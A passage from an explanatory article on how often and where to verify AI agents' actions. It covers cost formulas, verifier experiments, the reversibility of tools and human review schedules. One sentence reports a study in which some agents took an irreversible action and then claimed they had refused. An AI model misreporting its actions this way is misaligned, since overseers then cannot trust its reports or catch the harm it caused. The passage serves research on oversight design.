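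To train the small model, the researchers took 500 successful runs by two strong models and had several models propose other actions at each step. They carried out those actions to see what happened, and GPT-5.6 graded them. The small model learned from about 30,000 of these grades. The version that did best writes a checklist for the proposed action, then scores the action against it.

The researchers tested this on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two agents, one built on MiniMax-M2.7 and one on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Costs are relative to the same agent without checks:

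| Method | MiniMax: tasks solved | MiniMax: cost | DeepSeek: tasks solved | DeepSeek: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00× | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00× |
| Selection among three finished runs | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50× | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19× |
| Every step, with the agent's own model as verifier | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35× | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99× |
| Every step, with a small model as verifier | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26× | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03× |
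| Selective verification (SWE-Verifier) | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09× | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13× |

SWE-Verifier compared alternatives at 3.43% of steps with MiniMax and 3.59% with DeepSeek, or about one and a half steps per run. But the small model scored every proposed action to choose those steps, so the design runs a check that takes little compute at every step and occasionally triggers one that takes much more. The researchers counted the small model's computing as free, so a team that has to rent hardware for it would pay more than the table shows.

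### Which differences are large enough to trust

The differences in cost are large, but most of the differences in success are not. The ± figures are probably standard deviations over three runs of the whole benchmark. If so, the standard error of SWE-Verifier's 1.73-point gain with MiniMax is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.40^2 + 0.87^2}{3}} \approx 0.95.$$

With so few runs, the 95% interval for the gain is about −1 to +5 points. For DeepSeek, which gained 1.67 points, it is just below zero to about 4. Averaging the two gains narrows the interval to roughly 0.3 to 3 points, so a small real improvement is likely. Even that range is a little too favorable, because this version was the best of four and the researchers set its MiniMax threshold using 202 of the same tasks.

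In the table, spending three or four times as much on checks at every step brought no clear benefit. The table doesn't show that selective verification solves more tasks than checking every step, since those gaps are also within the noise. It also doesn't show that self-verification at every step hurts MiniMax, where the difference from no checking is 0.2 points.

Another version of SWE-Verifier is a reason for caution about small gains. It compared alternatives at only 0.45% of MiniMax's steps, or about once every five runs, yet solved 76.93% of tasks, a gain of 1.46 points. To account for the whole gain, those comparisons would have had to turn at least 7% of the affected runs from failure to success. That is possible, but chance could easily explain some of the gain.

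If the gain with MiniMax is real, each extra solved task costs about as much as five ordinary runs (0.09 divided by 0.0173). At the earlier price of 5 cents a step, that is about 12 dollars, which is cheap for a bug that would take a developer an hour to fix.

### How much shorter a run must become to pay for its checks

Better actions can shorten a run, so in principle checks could pay for themselves. Zou and colleagues work out when this would happen. Let $x$ be what an ordinary run spends on input tokens and $y$ what it spends on output tokens. Producing $n$ complete runs and choosing one costs about $n(x+y)$ plus the cost of choosing. Comparing $n$ actions at a share $c$ of the steps costs about

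$$C_{\text{gate}} + (1-z)\big\{(x+y) + c\,(n-1)(y+\alpha x) + c\,(\beta y + x)\big\}.$$

The first term in the braces is the cost of the ordinary run, and the second is the cost of the extra candidates. The candidates reuse the same history, for which providers charge a fraction $\alpha$ of the usual input price, but their output is charged at full price. The third term is the cost of the verifier, which reads the history and writes an assessment costing $\beta$ times the agent's output. $C_{\text{gate}}$ is the cost of deciding where to check, and $z$ is the fraction by which the run gets shorter.

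Suppose input costs four times as much as output over a run, reused input costs a fifth of the full price, $\beta$ is 2 and there are three candidates. With $y=1$, an ordinary run costs 5. With checks at every step and no shortening, the extra candidates add 3.6 and the verifier 6, for a total of 14.6. To get back to 5, the run would have to become 66% shorter:

| Share of steps checked | Shortening needed if the verifier costs money | Shortening needed if the verifier is free |
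|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66% | 42% |
| 15% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 9% | 3% |

The largest reductions were 17% for MiniMax and 19% for DeepSeek, both from self-verification at every step. These were far too small to offset the added cost of checking at every step, even with a free verifier. The formula also underestimates that cost. With a 17% reduction, it predicts about 2.4 times the baseline, but the measured cost was 3.35 times.

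### Periodic checks, closing checks and an agent that knows about them

Before building SWE-Verifier, the researchers ran a pilot on the same 500 tasks, with MiniMax choosing among its own proposed actions:

| Where the agent compared actions | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.2% | 2.16× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
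| Closing steps, when the agent was wrapping up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |
| Nearly every step, and the agent knew about the verifier | 99% | 70.2% | 1.40× |

Every row except the first is a single run of the benchmark. If single runs vary by about 1.4 points, the difference between two of them varies by about 2 points, so the 1.6-point lead of closing checks over periodic ones could easily be luck. Costs also vary. In the main experiment, a setting much like the second row's averaged 75.27% at 3.35 times the baseline cost.

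The drop to 70.2% with three candidates is too large to dismiss, and it happened again with five, when the agent solved 69.2%. In these runs the agent knew that a verifier would choose among its actions, and its instructions asked for varied alternatives. The runs became much shorter, but the agent's behaviour changed most when it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about the verifier from that of having to invent alternatives. Either way, it is safer to collect candidates without changing the agent's instructions.

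Another test varied the threshold on the 202 tasks whose outcomes differed most between runs. The agent solved 72.28% of them when one trained version of the small model compared its possible actions at 0.47% of steps, but 67.16% when the model did so at every step. Without checks, the agent solved 68.48%, with a spread of about 3.5 points. The researchers suggest that checking every step did worse because the small model was trained on clearly different actions, whereas an agent's own alternatives often differ only slightly. The model may recognise bad actions well but choose poorly between similar ones. If so, making it choose at every step adds mistakes.

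### Computer-use agents

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) compared periodic checks with final ones for agents that operate websites and desktop software. The final check ran whenever the agent declared the task finished. If the verifier rejected that claim, it gave feedback on why, and the agent continued. The periodic check ran every five steps and gave feedback in the same way.

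They also compared two ways of prompting the verifier, a general-purpose model that reads screenshots. The ordinary prompt asks it to reason about the run and give a verdict. The two-step prompt first asks how such a task is usually done, showing only the task and the opening screen, and then asks for a verdict on the run with that description in view. These are the average success rates over three runs:

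| Verifier and timing | OSWorld (desktop software) | VisualWebArena (websites) |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary prompt, at the end | 23.4% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary prompt, every five steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |
| Two-step prompt, at the end | 24.9% | 54.0% |
| Two-step prompt, every five steps | 26.5% | 54.9% |

Checking every five steps added between 0.8 and 1.6 points, while the better prompt added between 1.5 and 8.0. The gains from checking are small, since 1.6 points on OSWorld is about six of its 369 tasks. They also weren't consistent across programs. With the two-step prompt, periodic checks raised success from 36% to 47% in the email program Thunderbird but lowered it from 35% to 29% in the presentation program Impress.

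Periodic checks were tried on OSWorld because the agent could quickly get into a state that was hard to leave, for instance by deleting a file. On websites, the agent can usually go back a page, which may be why an early check helped less there.

The better prompt worked by making the verifier less agreeable. When Andrade and colleagues tested it on finished website runs, the catch rate rose from 47% to 71%, and the false alarm rate from 10% to 16%. The false alarms rarely caused failures because the agent could reconsider and submit the same answer again. In the live website runs, the verifier wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. The better prompt did use more tokens. With checks only at the end, it raised token use to 2.2 times that of the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary prompt.

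### Mathematics

The interval between checks is easier to vary in mathematics, because a partial solution is only text and a model can continue it in several ways at once. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) checked solutions every one, two, three or four steps, where a step is a passage of text ending in a blank line.

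At each check, a process reward model scores a set of partial solutions and keeps the best ones. With an interval of $g$ steps, each solution it keeps continues for $g-1$ steps without branching, then branches into several versions of the next step, which the model scores at the next check. The interval can range from one, which means checking every step, to the length of the whole solution, which means choosing once among finished solutions.

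The best interval depended on the model writing the solutions, which fits the spacing rule. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics solved about 88% of 500 competition problems with a check every three steps. With a check at every step, it solved about 87.5% and used four times as much computing. A general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters did best with a check at every step.

With plenty of computing, a 7-billion-parameter verifier used every second step beat a 1.5-billion-parameter one used at every step, but with little computing it did worse. Harder problems among the 500 needed more frequent checks, but longer intervals tended to work better on the AIME competition problems, which were harder still. Chen and colleagues suggest that the AIME problems may benefit from wider exploration, or that the verifier's step scores were less reliable on them.

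The researchers then used 250 separate problems to choose the interval between checks for each level of difficulty. With 64 solutions per problem, this gave 90.1% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for checking every step and 87.6% for selecting at the end, and it used about half the computing. A more varied search that checked every step scored 89.2%, so the lead over the best fixed method was less than one percentage point, or about five problems.

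Most of that saving came from writing less text rather than from checking less often. Suppose each surviving solution branches four ways. Over 12 steps, checking every step means the model writes 48 steps and the verifier gives 48 scores for each survivor. Checking every three steps reduces this to 24 steps and 16 scores. Changing the interval also changes how many alternatives the model explores, so an agent that follows a single path wouldn't get the same saving.

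### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) checked every step of a long run in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counted as failure.

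They gave each move to a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the position after it. For each move they sampled answers until one had $k$ more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers are the same, the chance of getting all $s$ moves right is

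$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right]^{-s}.$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, a run without voting should contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The researchers required a lead of three, and the run finished without an error. When errors are this rare, reaching that lead takes little more than three answers per move.

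In this setting, voting less often costs far more. If the model produced 1,000 moves before each vote, its answers would match only when all 1,000 moves agreed. According to the paper's cost formula, at the same error rate this would cost about 2.7 times as much as voting on each move, and voting every 10,000 moves would cost about 22,000 times as much.

Voting relies on errors being independent, and some weren't. The model's first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues therefore threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted instead of repairing them, which reduced shared errors.

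Several features of the puzzle make all this possible:

- Every move has exactly one right answer under the given strategy, so a program can count votes by looking for identical answers.
- The position of the disks contains everything the next call needs to know, so the prompt stays short and old mistakes don't clutter it.
- The researchers supplied the strategy, so no call had to make a plan.
- A proposed move has no effect until it wins the vote.

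A coding agent has almost none of these advantages. Two good next actions may look completely different, the right one may depend on something the agent read 30 steps ago, and every vote can favor a wrong diagnosis. Some parts of ordinary work nearly have these advantages, such as converting thousands of records by a fixed rule, but a short program can often do that work without a model, as it can with Towers of Hanoi.

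### Why the answers differ

| Experiment | What the check relied on | Frequency that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (Zou and colleagues) | A model's scores for proposed actions | About 3% of steps, mainly because of cost |
| Computer use (Andrade and colleagues) | A model's verdict on the run so far | Every five steps, by a small margin |
| Mathematics (Chen and colleagues) | A model's scores for partial solutions | Every step for a weak model, every two or three for stronger ones |
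| Towers of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues) | Agreement between repeated answers | Every step |

Base accuracy partly explains these results, but only when combined with the task's length and how many errors it can tolerate. The Hanoi model was right about 99.9% of the time and still needed a check at every step, because an error in any of its million moves could ruin the run. The MiniMax agent solved three quarters of its tasks without help in about 46 steps each, and agents like it can repair some of their own mistakes. A verifier had nothing to improve in most of the agent's steps.

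As in the earlier calculation with imperfect checks, a better verifier helped more than extra checks. On websites, the better prompt improved results several times as much as more frequent checks did. In the threshold test on coding tasks, a small model helped when it was used rarely but seemed to do harm when it was used at every step.

How often to check also depends on whether anyone can judge a step without knowing what comes later. Zou and colleagues describe a bug in a function that decides whether a web address belongs to a Git or a Mercurial repository. Three versions of a verifier each chose a different action from the same five proposals. The first chose a rewrite that fixed the reported addresses but still accepted malformed ones. The second, which could see the result of each action, chose a rewrite that would reject valid GitHub addresses. The third, which used a checklist, chose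 to test the reported addresses again before changing anything. The researchers preferred the third choice, but even that is debatable because the agent had already run much the same test. When the right choice is this unclear, checking more steps mostly produces more verdicts that are open to dispute.

Finally, the best frequency depends on prices. Across the prices that the researchers tried, self-verification at every step cost 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as no checking. Using a free local verifier still cost 2.1 to 2.3 times as much because the agent had to write the alternatives. A code check that runs in a second and needs no alternatives avoids both expenses, so these results give no reason to avoid running such checks at every step.

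### Comparing frequencies on one's own tasks

These experiments used particular models and benchmarks, so a team with a lot of agent work should run its own comparison. It should test at least four plans: no checks until the work is delivered, one check at the end, checks at a fixed interval and checks at selected steps. Each plan should use the same model, tools and verifier, so that only the timing of the checks differs. The team should set thresholds and intervals on one group of tasks and compare the plans on another.

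Checks add to the cost of a run, and spending the same money another way might have helped just as much. To account for this, experimenters can set the same spending limit per task for every plan and use whatever is left under the cheaper plans for something else, such as longer reasoning or a second attempt. They can also run each plan at several budgets and plot success against cost. One plan is clearly worse than another only if the agent solves fewer tasks with it for the same money.

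**Repeated runs.** If a benchmark of 500 tasks varies by about 1.2 points between runs, a team needs about seven runs of each plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points, and about 24 for a difference of 1 point. With 50 similar tasks, the spread between runs would be nearly 4 points, and the team would need about ten times as many runs for the same precision. Most teams can't do that many runs and should look only for large differences. Alternating between the plans, instead of finishing one before starting the next, also helps in case the provider changes the model partway through.

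Running the same tasks more times doesn't show whether the result holds for other tasks. To estimate that, the team can draw a thousand random samples from its task set, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculate the difference between two plans for each one. If the sign of the difference often changes between samples, the result depends on a few tasks.

**Total cost** includes rejected alternatives, repeated work, the verifier, the model that decides where to check, any rented hardware and the time people spend on false alarms. The number of steps is a poor measure of this cost. In the main experiment, MiniMax's runs were shortest with self-verification but cost more than three times as much.

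**Escaped errors.** The team also has to count faulty work that passed every check, using hidden tests or a careful review that none of the plans had access to. Otherwise a lenient verifier will look good simply because it accepts more. Suppose two plans each attempt 300 tasks, and each escaped error costs 20 dollars to put right:

| | Final check only | Checks at selected steps and at the end |
|---|---|---|
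| Cost of runs and checks | $750 | $900 |
| Results accepted | 250 | 225 |
| Faulty results among them | 40 | 15 |
| Sound results accepted | 210 | 210 |
| Cost including escaped errors | $1,550 | $1,200 |
| Cost per sound result | $7.38 | $5.71 |

Both plans deliver 210 sound results, and the first has a higher acceptance rate and a lower computing cost. The second spends 150 dollars more on checking but lets 25 fewer errors escape, so it is cheaper overall if an escaped error costs more than 6 dollars.

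## Choosing which steps to check

Deming's rule can also pick which steps of a run to check, once it allows for errors that a check misses. If the agent makes an error at a step with probability $e$, the error does harm $h$ if it passes, and the check's catch rate is $q$, a check that costs $c$ is worth running when

$$e \times h \times q > c.$$

Here $h$ is only the harm we can prevent by finding the error at this check instead of the next one, and $c$ includes any time wasted on false alarms.

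Suppose the online shop asks an agent to combine two customer databases. The agent reads a file describing the old columns, chooses a schema (the layout of the new tables), and later deletes duplicate records from the live database, which has no backup. These figures are invented but plausible:

| Step | Chance of error | Harm if it passes | Catch rate | Expected saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
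| Reading the file | 0.5% | $1 | 50% | $0.0025 | $0.05 |
| Choosing the schema | 10% | $60 | 70% | $4.20 | $0.50 |
| Deleting records | 1% | $20,000 | 80% | $160 | $2 |

Checking the reading step isn't worthwhile. If the agent misreads the file, it will probably notice soon, or the schema check will catch the result. The schema and deletion checks are both clearly worthwhile. The agent is less likely to make a mistake in the deletion than in the schema, but the deletion check is far more valuable. It would be worthwhile even if only one deletion in 8,000 were wrong. The estimates could be off by a factor of five without changing any of these decisions.

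### Actions that cannot be undone

A check after the deletion might find the mistake but couldn't bring the records back, so its expected saving would be close to zero. Actions like this belong in a separate class because they have to be checked before they take effect. The agent's own account can't replace that check. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents hold back when they shouldn't act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then reported that they had refused.

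To list these actions, a designer can go through every tool the agent can use and ask what would happen after a mistaken call. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort calls into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading an order |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved copy | Editing a private file |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee |
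| Hard to recover | Another person or an outside process | Changing who has access to an account |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Deleting unique data without a backup |

An action is restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A tool the designer can't classify counts as irreversible. Whether an action is restorable also depends on the arguments passed to the tool, since the same database tool can read a record or delete it.

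Waghmare and Sufi applied these classes to 536 tools and rated 21.5% of them irreversible. The ratings are debatable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a class for actions that are harder to undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat any message to outsiders as irreversible. The stricter label is safer for choosing checks, because a correction doesn't help if the first email contained someone's medical records.

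An action can have an undo command and still not be restorable. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file removed the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later work. Undoing a commit (a saved set of code changes) during an unfinished merge restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. Designers should try each undo procedure in a test copy, including after someone else has made a change.

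Irreversible actions are rare in most agent work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share may be higher in other work.

Irreversible actions have the same priority even when they are rare, because the selection rule applies to one action at a time. Their rarity only makes checking all of them cheaper. At 2 dollars a check, checking the 0.8% of steps that are irreversible costs an average of 74 cents per 46-step run, compared with 92 dollars for checking every step. Random sampling is a poor way to find errors in these actions, because checking a random 3% of steps would miss 97% of them.

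Blocking every irreversible action, instead of checking it, can stop an agent from completing its tasks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a system that scores each action from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible). A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, and the system blocks anything below 0.8, so one irreversible step is enough to block a sequence. On simulated customer service tasks, average task completion scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but on retail tasks gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores don't measure harm prevented, so the blocking may have had benefits they don't show. But customers often want things that an agent can't undo, so a check should establish whether the action is right, not only whether it is reversible.

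Changing the action is often better than checking it. Zhai and colleagues recommend reversible tools and workflows that leave irreversible steps until late. If the shop's agent first copied the duplicate records to an archive, a wrong deletion might cost 50 dollars to repair instead of 20,000. The 2-dollar check would then save only 40 cents on average, so the shop could drop it. The agent would still have to confirm that the copy was complete before deleting anything.

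### Finding the most vulnerable steps

For steps the agent can undo, a designer needs to know where an error would do the most damage to the final result. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, measured this by deliberately inserting errors. They had a language model split each task into a graph of subtasks, in which each subtask's output goes to the subtasks that depend on it.

The researchers first ran each workflow normally, then planted a fault at one node and reran everything after it. They used three kinds of fault, in proportions taken from an earlier study of real failures:

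- **Wrong output** (53%): they replaced the node's output with a faulty one.
- **Wrong instructions** (29%): they changed the subtask the node had to do.
- **Lost context** (19%): they removed some or all of the earlier history.

If $y$ is the normal final result and $y'$ is the result with the fault, a node's vulnerability is the average loss of accuracy between them:

$$\text{vulnerability}(n) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{faults}}[\Delta(y, y')].$$

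The experiments used a sampling temperature of zero to reduce random variation. They covered more than 100 graphs and 15,000 runs on instruction-following, mathematics and coding tasks. Final nodes were the most vulnerable because nothing after them could correct a mistake. First nodes came next, since a misread instruction affected everything that followed. Nodes in between were the least vulnerable, but their vulnerability increased with the number of inputs they combined. The number of nodes that used a node's output made little difference.

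With a budget of $k$ checks, Sherlock checks the final node, then the first node, then the others in order of how many inputs they combine, until it has used all $k$. In tests with the same budget and the same way of choosing verifiers, this placement consistently gave higher final accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks.

Vulnerability corresponds to $h$ in the selection rule, because it measures the damage from an error at a node, not how often errors occur there. A team with labelled logs could also estimate the error rate $e$ and rank nodes by $e \times h$, which might give a different order.

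Sherlock also chooses a verifier for each node, using a small trained model that weighs the expected gain in accuracy against cost. This choice matters because a single check could cost up to 53 times as much as the work it checked. More expensive verifiers weren't always better, and some lowered accuracy. The complete system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over no checking, but that figure combines the effects of where checks were placed and which verifiers were used.

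### Working while a check runs

A run that waits for each check can become very slow. Sherlock lets the next nodes start with the unchecked output while the verifier runs. If the verifier leaves that output essentially unchanged, Sherlock keeps the later work. Otherwise, it discards all the work that depended on the old output and reruns those nodes with the corrected one.

The system works ahead only as far as it can get before the verifier finishes. If the verifier agrees with the original output with probability $m$, the expected waste is

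$$(1-m)\sum_j \left(C_j^{\text{work}} + C_j^{\text{check}}\right),$$

where the sum covers the nodes started early. Suppose an agent works three steps ahead at 5 cents a step, with no checks on those steps. If $m$ is 80%, the expected waste is 3 cents. If $m$ is 10%, as it was for some verifiers on tool tasks, it is 13.5 cents, and almost all of the early work is wasted.

Sherlock judges whether a revision changes the meaning by measuring how much wording the original and revised outputs share. This worked fairly well for ordinary text but was no better than chance for code and mathematics, so Sherlock always rolls back in those two domains. Even so, the average time to a fully checked result fell by 22% on the instruction-following benchmark, 31% on mathematics and 49% on coding. The method saves time but not computation, because discarded work still uses compute.

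An agent with real tools needs one more restriction. It should wait for all outstanding checks before an irreversible action.

### What carries over to an open-ended run

Ro and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, for the main work, and a planner drew each graph before that work began. But an open-ended agent chooses each step as it goes, so a designer can't count the step's inputs in advance.

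The result for final nodes should carry over well, because no later step can repair a run's final output. The result for first nodes also fits the failed command-line runs described earlier, where the decisive error usually came early. In an open-ended run, the equivalent of the first nodes is the agent's interpretation of the task and its early plan.

The result for nodes with many inputs is harder to apply to an ordinary agent, because every step can draw on the whole history. The closest equivalents are probably steps that combine separate findings, such as merging work from several subagents or deciding on a diagnosis after reading several files.

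The low priority of middle nodes is the finding least certain to apply to other tasks. Later nodes in Sherlock's workflows could often correct an earlier answer, but agents in the FeatureArc coding tasks built on faulty code without noticing, and most later stages failed. A middle step may therefore need a check if later steps build on its result instead of reworking it. A team can test this on its own tasks by planting errors in saved states and letting the agent finish.

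### Fixed rules and triggers

A fixed rule, such as checking before every deletion, depends only on the kind of step. A trigger starts a check in response to something that happens during the run.

**Low confidence** is a poor trigger for checks partway through a long run. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models state their confidence at every step of difficult research tasks. They measured how well confidence separated failed runs from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.85 at the end of a run, but no higher than 0.60 halfway through and below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Combining confidence with four other signals didn't help. Retrying finished runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening earlier.

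Even a signal that identifies failing runs may not show where to intervene. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of help, such as feedback from a critic or an action from a stronger model, at every step except the last in 1,864 runs. The agent then finished the run each time, producing about 82,000 new endings. Measures of uncertainty were moderately good at identifying failing runs, scoring up to 0.73 on the same scale, but ranking a run's steps by uncertainty gave almost no guide to where help worked best. Help at a random step of a successful run also did harm, lowering the run's score by an average of up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other.

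The researchers then trained a trigger to predict how much help would improve the result, and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. It raised scores in all 12 settings, by 1 to 26 points, and beat the best of five uncertainty-based triggers in 11 of them. This supports choosing steps by expected benefit rather than by risk alone. But training the trigger required thousands of replayed runs, which many teams can't produce. SWE-Verifier's learned trigger needed less data.

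**Repeated failures** are much easier to detect. A program can count identical errors with very little computation, and could have stopped some of the failed command-line runs in which agents kept repeating the same approach. But it won't detect silent errors, such as the website that GPT-5 built in the wrong directory.

**A change of plan** can be a sensible trigger for a check if such changes are rare. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Checking at every change would mean a check about every four steps, mostly on ideas the agent would soon abandon. Early confidence is a poor guide partly because it often concerns a search the agent later drops.

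In coding, an agent commits more clearly when it moves from investigating a problem to fixing it. In a pilot by Zou and colleagues, the agent solved 76.2% of tasks when it compared alternatives during the fix phase, which covered 9% of steps. That was about one percentage point more than with checks every five steps, a difference that may be due to chance.

Most teams should start with fixed checks on irreversible actions and the final output. A failure counter is easy to add, and low confidence is most useful at the end of the run, for deciding whether to retry.

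### Spending a limited budget on strong verifiers

When a team can't afford every worthwhile check, it should start with those that save the most per dollar. In the shop example, the deletion check saves \$80 for each dollar spent and the schema check saves \$8.40. The team should recalculate after each choice, because a second check on the same step has fewer errors left to catch.

Itkin (2026), in *How Much Does Correctness Cost?*, studies a related problem in which many weak agents repeatedly move their answers towards those of their neighbours in a network, while a small number of more expensive correctors pull the answers towards the truth. A corrector reduces the error by less when more correctors are already in place. Itkin proves that trying every possible starting group of up to three correctors, then repeatedly adding the one that reduces the error most per dollar, achieves at least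 63% of the greatest possible reduction.

The choice between a few strong correctors and many medium ones depends on how quickly quality rises with cost. Itkin measured this by asking models of different sizes to choose between a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and recording the probability they gave the right one. On factual questions with the evidence supplied, this probability rose from 0.86 with a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.94 with a 1.7-billion-parameter one, then levelled off near 0.95. Larger models added little, so many medium correctors were better. On predicting a program's output, models up to 1.7 billion parameters were at chance and one with 14 billion reached 0.72, so a few strong correctors made more sense for that task.

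The position of the correctors also mattered. In a network of 25 language-model agents, six of them fixed on a false answer, the true answer had an even chance of winning with about two correctors on the best-connected agents, or about seven placed at random. The advantage disappeared when the agents had full evidence and relied on it instead of copying their neighbours.

The result about position comes from a network of agents copying each other, so it doesn't transfer directly to a single agent working through a task. The result about cost is more useful. Before paying for a stronger verifier, a team should measure how much better it is on the kind of step it would check.

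### When a second verifier adds little

A second verifier is worth much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two verifiers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses have correlation $\phi$. The chance that both miss an error is

$$0.3^2 + \phi \times 0.3 \times 0.7.$$

For the schema step, where an error costs 60 dollars and occurs 10% of the time, a second verifier adds this much:

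| Correlation between misses | Combined catch rate | Extra expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | $1.26 |
| 0.57 | 79% | $0.54 |
| 0.88 | 73% | $0.15 |

If the second check also costs 50 cents, it is clearly worthwhile when the misses are unrelated, breaks even at 0.57 and loses money at 0.88.

*ROUTEAUDIT* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported the two higher correlations, which it measured between all the verifiers' errors, not only their misses. It tested three language-model verifiers on answers to grade-school mathematics problems. In three of four setups, a single verifier was as accurate as the full set, at about 90%, and needed a half to two thirds fewer calls. The verifiers judged the same answers, and two of them used the same model, which probably explains much of the overlap in their errors.

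Hu and colleagues also trained 480 routers, small models that decide which verifiers to use on each problem. At the main price they tested, none did better than the best fixed choice of verifiers. In an earlier comparison, savings from dropping redundant verifiers might have been mistaken for savings from routing.

The experiment can't rule out a useful router. It had only a 44% chance of detecting a true improvement of three percentage points, and a router that always made the best choice might have gained up to 4.5 points. It also used small models and only one kind of problem. None of the verifiers ran code, so a team that already has a model judge may still gain a lot from adding a test suite, because the two are likely to miss different errors.

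## Deciding when a person should look

A person can catch errors that a second language model would miss. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers who reviewed code after several rounds of agent review explained that "agents and humans catch different types of errors". But unlike a check written in code, a person gets tired after many reviews, and each request takes them away from other work.

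A person can answer an agent's question in 30 seconds and then need much longer to get back into their own work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes during architecture or security work.

The reviewer also has to work out what the agent has done so far. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) had only a superficial understanding of code they hadn't written. After each correction, they felt they had to review all of it again because the agent might have changed other parts.

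Agents that take over partial work have the same problem. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task and had other agents finish it. Successors that received notes or a record of the earlier steps needed 20–59% fewer steps at the median than those that saw only the code. The study didn't test people, but a reviewer who sees only the changed files is missing the same information.

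### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) include this human work in a model of when to ask for a check. They first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks each, including travel booking, image editing and a cooking video game. After the first task, participants checked only at the end of each task.

Most of the 40 trials followed the same pattern. The participant looked at the result to confirm it. If something was wrong, they read the history from the beginning to diagnose the problem, then told the agent how to correct the faulty step. The agent redid everything from that step on. All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 included a diagnosis and 33 included a correction.

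Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Some agents let users step in at any time, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look. They had to keep watching, which defeated the purpose of using an agent.

### The expected time until the next check

Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step $i$, and the next check comes after step $j$. Zhou and colleagues write the expected time to finish from there as

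$$T_{i,j} = t^{\,j}_{\text{confirm}} + P_{i,j}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{i,m}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} t^{\,k}_{\text{diagnose}} + t^{\,m}_{\text{correct}} + \sum_{k=m}^{j} t^{\,k}_{\text{redo}} + V_{m-1}\right).$$

The terms follow the pattern from the eight-person study:

- $t^{\,j}_{\text{confirm}}$ is the time the user needs to confirm the work at step $j$.
- $P_{i,j}$ is the chance that all the steps since $i$ are right, found by multiplying their success rates. The user then continues from step $j$, and $V_j$ is the expected time from there under the best schedule.
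- $F_{i,m}$ is the chance that the first error is at step $m$. The user inspects each step from $i+1$ to $m$ and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps $m$ to $j$. The work is now confirmed only up to step $m-1$, so the expected time from there is $V_{m-1}$.

The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time whatever the schedule.

Each value of $V$ depends mostly on values for later steps, so the calculation starts at the end of the run and works backwards. At each step it compares every possible place for the next check and selects the one with the lowest expected time. An error in the next step returns the run to the same point, so $V_i$ appears on both sides of its equation, which must then be solved for $V_i$.

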